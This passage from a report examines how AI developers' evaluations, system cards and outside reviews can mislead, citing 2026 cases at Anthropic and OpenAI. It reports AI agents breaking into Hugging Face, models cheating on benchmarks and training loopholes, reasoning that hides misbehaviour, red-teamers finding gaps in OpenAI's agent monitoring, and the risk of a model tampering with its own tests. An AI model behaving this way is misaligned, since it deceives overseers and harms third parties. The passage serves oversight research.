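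| Transcripts missing from Anthropic's first search | Between one and five weeks | Gathering transcripts for METR | Anthropic's count of three incidents |

Neither of Anthropic's discoveries came from a routine check. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, Anthropic might have gone on using the same tests, and these incidents would not have become case reports. Published cases come from organisations willing to look for their mistakes and admit them. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how common such faults are, and a developer with none may not have looked for them.

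In a systematic review in April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including broken tasks, misconfiguration and loopholes that let a model cheat. These environments were for training models rather than testing them, so the figure doesn't apply directly to evaluation tools. After the July incidents, Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found various misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, and without the review they would probably never have become public.

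Two independent searches make it possible to estimate how many faults both missed. If one search finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m faults appear in both, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m, a formula biologists use to estimate animal populations. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks in τ-bench and the team at Amazon flagged 24, with 20 in common. The estimated total is therefore 30. Together the two teams found 29, so by this estimate they missed about one.

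The method assumes that a fault missed by one search is no harder than any other for the second search to find. If both searches tend to miss the same faults, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Anthropic's two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, which would imply that none remain. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic designed both searches and both relied on AI to read the transcripts.

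Another of Anthropic's mistakes was the missing safeguards in its contractors' conversations. The company said that discovering this gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", The Next Web reports.

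## How evaluation results enter developers' reports and release decisions

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that reports the model's tests and safety findings. Only a few of the scores in a card affect whether the company's own rules allow the release. Two findings from 2026, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, show how companies use such scores to reach a decision. In both cases, the scores could not settle a question, so people used their judgement.

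### Claude Opus 4.6 and the work of a junior researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company then had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company reached its finding. Anthropic had set scores in advance on a group of research tasks, and a model scoring below them was clearly short of the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. But they didn't show that it had, because the tasks are much shorter than a researcher's real projects.

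Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions instead, including a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer with the scaffolds available now or soon. Some felt it might already be close with a powerful enough scaffold. That view has some support from one test, in which an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on AI chips.

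One team at Anthropic criticised the evidence that others had gathered. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and released it under the company's third safety level. Anthropic also prepared the report on sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required, so the finding made less difference than it might seem.

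If the 16 employees were a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with as many as 17% of staff disagreeing. A bigger worry is that they all work for the company whose model they were judging, and probably use it in similar ways. But the survey shares no code with the test software, so a bug in a grader couldn't have directly caused the result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's estimate of the risk from automated research also rests primarily on this survey.

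Anthropic has since based some conclusions on comparisons between models. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5, and judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

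Comparing two models cancels out faults that affect both equally, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it may repeat the mistake for every model it measures against Mythos 5. This risk is an inference, though it is documented that Anthropic reasons from such comparisons.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

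Neither condition contains a test score. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By the launch on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. In this benchmark, the model has to attack 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a 2024 flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore added an internal version containing only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra still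 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also replaced the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test covering 183 vulnerabilities. That grader often failed to identify whether an attack used the intended vulnerability, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI now has an AI agent read each run and decide, and has reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. The change is probably right, but it makes the new scores hard to compare with those in earlier system cards.

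The most persuasive evidence came from human experts at OpenAI, who gave the model a web browser and an operating-system kernel to attack and supervised it without offering any ideas. The model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the success was partly a false pass. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke through the kernel's protections within 12 hours.

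Irregular's outside tests were less conclusive. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI describes successes against only two hardened targets, although one of its conditions refers to "many" systems, so its judgement seems slightly more cautious than the published evidence requires. OpenAI still released the model after its leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. For Opus 4.6, by contrast, judgement supported a reassuring conclusion when the tests no longer could.

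### What a reader can check

The table compares the staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence, with OpenAI's hacking tests. Besides those already described, the hacking tests include ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws to exploit, and two smaller tests with 262 and 22 tasks.

| | Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 16 people | 41, 183, 869, 262 and 22 tasks |
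| Software version | Does not apply | Identified for ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro |
| Failed runs | Does not apply | No count in the text |
| Grader | Employees' own judgement | Code, AI agents and OpenAI's experts |
| Human review | A second internal team reviewed the overall finding | Experts checked the browser and kernel attacks |
| Outside replication | Outsiders cannot repeat it | Irregular ran different tests |

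Anthropic gives much more detail about its Terminal-Bench score than about its hacking tests. It names the harness, the type of computer and the memory limits, and reports 15 runs of each of the 89 tasks, so an outsider could come close to repeating the test. Secrecy about hacking tests is partly justified, because details could help attackers, but it can make the evidence behind a release decision harder to check than an ordinary benchmark score.

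Knowing how a developer counts refusals can matter as much as knowing the number of questions. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and a warning level of 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, but often refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counts those responses as successes, which adds 16 questions and raises the score to 90%. OpenAI publishes both figures, so readers can see that the counting rule put the model above the warning level.

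Another reassuringly low biology score looks suspicious. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins binds to its target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, as did a version without safety refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain the zero, but Anthropic's rule of thumb would suggest that the task is broken.

OpenAI found a fault when it read transcripts from this test. The model wasn't supposed to know that each set contained exactly one correct protein, but some earlier versions had learned this from a variable whose name included "single_true". A model that knew this could score about 20% by guessing at random. OpenAI is retiring the test. Its finding on biological weapons doesn't depend on this test, because the model also stayed below the Critical level on the four tests that OpenAI is keeping or adding.

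### Claude's part in testing Claude

Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 card that its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could use this work to influence the tests of its abilities, but it did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. This was because it thinks its current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals.

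That reasoning may be partly circular. If Opus 4.6 helped repair the tests for harmful goals, the results of those tests are weaker evidence that the model could be trusted to repair them. Anthropic doesn't specify which tests the model worked on, so readers can't tell how far this problem extends.

A model can damage a test without having harmful goals. If it misunderstands a task, it may "fix" the grader to match its misunderstanding, so that both share the same error and the model passes. Such an error could get through because, as Anthropic warns, teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The model's role is documented, but Anthropic reports no case in which this happened, so any effect on the scores is speculation.

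Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of the model's system card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls for independent evaluators with real authority, but credits Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would not. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* adds that graders from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

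OpenAI also used automation to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave in its coding product. It had the model continue 54,218 of its staff's past tasks, while a language model simulated the tool results and an automated monitor looked for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it missed more of the new model's misbehaviour than the old model's, the improvement would be smaller than it looks. This is a reasonable concern because OpenAI found elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour.

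### An index of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make these ratings.

A fixed error rate can't explain such a rise. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading 2% of the work that people led, the February figure would already have been about 2%. But the error rate could have changed. For example, if Claude began writing more of the project records, those records might have made its contribution look larger. Having people rate a sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings would help settle this.

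According to Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report found that AI had made the company's internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It still rated the overall risk from automated research as low.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervising and correcting Claude takes time. The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done.

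### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI revised several scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post from 3 September with the version online a day later.

| Model and test | First copy | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
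| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath's hardest problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath's hardest problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a lower rate is better. The last figure came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company was considering a return to 5.5%. Some changes favoured competitors, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test.

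OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was also unsurprised by the changes, because test settings usually keep shifting in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

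Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that the system card gives barely any details about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The card describes the test as a set of real conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It doesn't give the number of questions, although it gives the size of most of its hacking and biology tests.

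Chance is a poor explanation for the drop however many questions the test had, because both models' rates fell together and later returned to exactly their old values. A temporary change in the questions, the grader or the settings seems more likely. The missing number of questions still matters, because random variation could fairly easily move a 4.2% rate by two points on a test of about 400 questions, but not on one of 10,000.

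The FrontierMath figures all match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the test probably had 41 problems, and the drop from 87.8% to 78% was probably a difference of four. Reporting the best of several attempts can noticeably raise the score on such a small test, and OpenAI states in the post that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning setting. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 41 problems at every setting, the best of five runs would average about 87%. The effect would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and never solved others.

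Choosing the best setting may also explain why the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to more than 99.9% in the post. ARC Prize had measured 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. This explanation is inferred from the matching numbers, and OpenAI described the change only as a normal adjustment.

At least one error remained in the system card after the launch. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because the tests were misconfigured. The change log doesn't give the old scores, so someone with only the current version can't tell how large the error was.

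### Which results get a second look

Developers often find faults in an evaluation because a result surprises them, as Anthropic did with Terminal-Bench and OpenAI with ARC-AGI-3. They have less reason to check a score that matches their expectations.

Checking disappointing results more often than welcome ones can bias a set of scores even if every correction is right. Suppose a developer has 100 test results. A fault makes 50 of them seven points too low, and another makes the other 50 seven points too high, so the average is correct. The team investigates disappointing results and repairs 40 of the low ones but only five of the high ones. The remaining faults raise the average by about 2.5 points. In a test of dangerous abilities, where developers hope for low scores, the same habit would make a model look safer than it is.

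Changes to the Opus 4.6 card document a harmless case of selective checking. After an improved detector found three more cases of cheating on BrowseComp, the web-search test, Anthropic lowered its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It rechecked only the best-scoring setup and not the others on the same chart. This selection worked against Anthropic's interest, because it looked for inflated results where its score was highest.

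The corrected score also depends on how the developer treats the affected answers. Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers wrong. When the detector flagged 11 answers from a version with several agents, Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. At that rate, about two of the three single-agent answers might also have been correct on a rerun.

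It is well documented that developers investigate surprising results. Companies rarely publish checks that found nothing, so the claim that developers neglect results they expect is an inference. Some may check ordinary results routinely.

### Figures that lose their conditions

A score can also lose important details when somebody copies it, even within one document. The main table in the Opus 4.6 card gives Opus 4.6 65.4% on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.2 64.7%, which looks like a near tie. The detailed results show that the 64.7% is for GPT-5.2-Codex running in OpenAI's own software. In the harness that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5%. Anthropic favored its competitor by using the higher score, but someone who saw only the table would underestimate the gap between the models under the same conditions.

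Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says CORE-Bench scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. It doesn't mention that a change of scaffold and manual corrections to the grading raised Opus 4.5's score. The model could do most of the tasks, so the conclusion about its ability holds. The apparent speed of progress is less reliable, because the early and late scores came from different setups.

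News reports shorten results further. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists the "perfect 100%" on ExploitBench among its key points without OpenAI's warning about memorised flaws. The mistaken comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores from two harnesses spread in the same way.

Sometimes the number's meaning also changes. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a widely shared post that turned this into a claim about 80% of the company's engineers.

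Corrections to a developer's report may not reach people who copied the original results and don't return to the report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first included a chart with scores from the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize test. It also said that the model had trained only on the public training questions, but the model had trained on the public test questions too. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores from questions that the model had not trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave one test a limit of a million tokens, and a correction six days later changed this to an unlimited budget.

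These cases document how evaluation results come to be reported without the conditions under which they were measured. They don't show that a missing caveat led a developer to release a model or a customer to choose one. That is plausible, but proving it would require records of what the decision-makers had read and believed.

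## What outside reviewers have been able to check

An outside reviewer can run new tests on a company's model or read the company's existing results. Each approach finds errors that the other misses. In the earlier example, crashes lowered the score to 48.4% when the true success rate was 55%. A reviewer who only reads the company's report sees 48.4% and can ask how the harness counted crashes. One who runs the same tasks in a separate harness might get close to 55%, and would then want to know why the scores differ. But a careful reader might notice that the company drew too strong a conclusion from an accurate score, which running the tests again won't show.

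### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August and described the exercise as the first of its kind.

In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, a team with no stake in making the model look safe tested it with tests and graders that its developer had not written, though a competitor may want the model to look unsafe. The exchange did much less to check the developer's own software. OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude, so a bug in Anthropic's harness could stay hidden unless the companies measured the same behaviour and compared their results.

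The graders need checking too. A gap between two companies' models in an exchange like this could come partly from a grader that suits one style of reply, and someone has to read the replies to find out. Such a grader probably explains part of Gemini's lead on PHYBench.

### Outside tests of new models

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it lets the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, the topics included long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

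Even testers who use their own methods may have to take the developer's word for some things. METR had AI review GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. That is reasonable, but a developer can answer honestly and still be wrong, as Anthropic was when it mistakenly believed that its hacking tests had no internet connection.

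METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do so because anyone can download those models. METR accepts no payment for testing companies' models, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free tokens. A developer could refuse to provide these next time, so METR isn't completely free of pressure.

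In February and March 2026, METR assessed four companies as a whole instead of waiting for each new model. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could include.

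Government testers at CAISI also found problems when they worked with OpenAI in July 2025 on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. They discovered two previously unknown flaws. They first thought the product's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws, but on further analysis they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. A team with less time might well have reported the reassuring first conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as an example of outside testing that led to security improvements.

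### What METR could learn from Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports that assess how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews rely mainly on Anthropic's own evidence.

METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

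In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Rerunning Anthropic's tests could not have exposed this weakness, because it was in the report's argument.

Some reviewers have had much less evidence to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". They had no transcripts that could have revealed an error if a faulty grader had produced one of the report's figures.

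METR reviewed another section of the same report in much more depth, spending 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, with access to extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

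The private data also showed how close Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was to a factor of two, which the public report said had "not yet" been reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

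METR's estimate also depends partly on data that Anthropic produced. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A better harness introduced partway through could look like faster progress, as the change of scaffold did on CORE-Bench. METR also used informal polls and interviews, in which staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the polls are much weaker evidence than a measured change in output.

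Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for their findings. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check that part of the reasoning.

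Anthropic also had Claude review part of its risk report, which took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that Claude first pointed out its own conflict of interest, then criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The review seems to have been useful, but it wasn't independent, because the reviewer was a version of the product under review.

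Even reviewers with deeper access need claims specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could show to be true or false. A reviewer can check whether a model scored 48.4%, but it is much less clear how to check that a risk is "very low". Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her personal view.

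### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran a pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could attack the system themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's description of how well it worked.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two external researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards.

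OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the monitoring had real weaknesses in July, but weak evidence about how well it works now. To check the fixes, someone would have to repeat the attacks and try variations of them.

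METR had published the results of a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and also found several new vulnerabilities. One or two outsiders found problems at each company within three weeks, so they probably missed some.

Reviewers can also have deep access but only briefly. In August, METR investigated why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators could form their own view of the agents' behaviour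 in that week, but six days is a short time for an incident with so many transcripts.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems or staff. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

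Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model tests and other assessments, but said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage.

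By late November, no public report from METR's review of the July hacking incidents was easy to find. The Indian Express described the review on 8 November as separate from the report on automated research. METR's list of updates from 23 November doesn't mention the review, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for the review.

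### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered access to resources such as model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI also linked the work to the White House accord it signed in September.

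Transluce's assignment is the closest to an audit of evaluation tools. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training, looking for what they miss and how they could be improved.

METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the selected run, read transcripts from training and testing, and run experiments on relevant checkpoints. METR could therefore compare OpenAI's recorded results with its own. The agreement for the other assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, was still preliminary.

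Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are more specific than "the risk is low", which partly addresses Cotra's complaint. The claim about internal use is still hard to prove, but planting known examples in the records would show how much Apollo's search misses.

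Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire still has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, though the refusal could be a sign of independence.

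Critics say the work is worthwhile but falls short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help reviewers find their blind spots, which fits cases where an evaluator didn't know what to ask about.

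Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for using what they learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This answers part of the complaint about staff, but it doesn't give assessors the same access as an employee.

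### Who controls publication

Reviewers may find a fault and still be unable to tell the public about it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had reportedly progressed by 8 October.

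The terms differ a lot between reviews, even when the same organisation does the reviewing.

| Review | Company's power over publication | What reviewers could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI could redact information | Redactions important to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact the summary | No redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
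| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on automated research | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether it did, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
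| METR's embedded work at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Objections to a redaction, without the missing information |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

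Companies have a legitimate reason to want some control, because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor and outside organisations can suffer security breaches. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Proposed precautions include having company staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would protect secrets, but an observer could make employees less candid, and the ban would make it harder for one reviewer to compare the companies' tools.

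The information a company wants to protect may also be what readers need. Anthropic could not change METR's conclusion about automated research, but its redactions force readers to take part of that conclusion on trust. The companies also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid disputes over publication. There is no evidence that this changed any of these reviews.

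### Whether companies act on the findings

The largest study of what happens after outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

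The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

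The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments didn't do much more in public. The team documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

This is strong evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on an outside finding, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore such findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers, or may credit its own staff with the fix. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Some findings may also concern models that a company was about to replace.

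Outsiders can't easily confirm whether the fixes made after the METR and Redwood pilot worked. OpenAI says the findings helped strengthen its safeguards, which is more acknowledgement than most findings in the study received. But its public statement doesn't identify each change, and the reviewers hadn't tested the changes. A convincing response to a fault in an evaluation tool would include the old score, the corrected score and a rerun by someone other than the team that fixed it.

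## What an independent audit would require

Outside reviews of AI developers vary so much partly because nobody has settled what an audit should include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes a detailed proposal. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Many of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it.

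### Testing a model and verifying a claim

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 48.4% of attempts at a set of hacking tasks. An outside evaluator might give the model other hacking tasks and report a success rate of 55%. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that the 48.4% was wrong, because the tasks were different. To verify the developer's claim, someone has to examine how its software produced the number.

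Brundage and colleagues define an audit as including both activities and relying on private information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through the developer's servers, and a few private documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and abilities that take skill to elicit |
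| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews and some of the model's internal workings | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and anything else that raises concern | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
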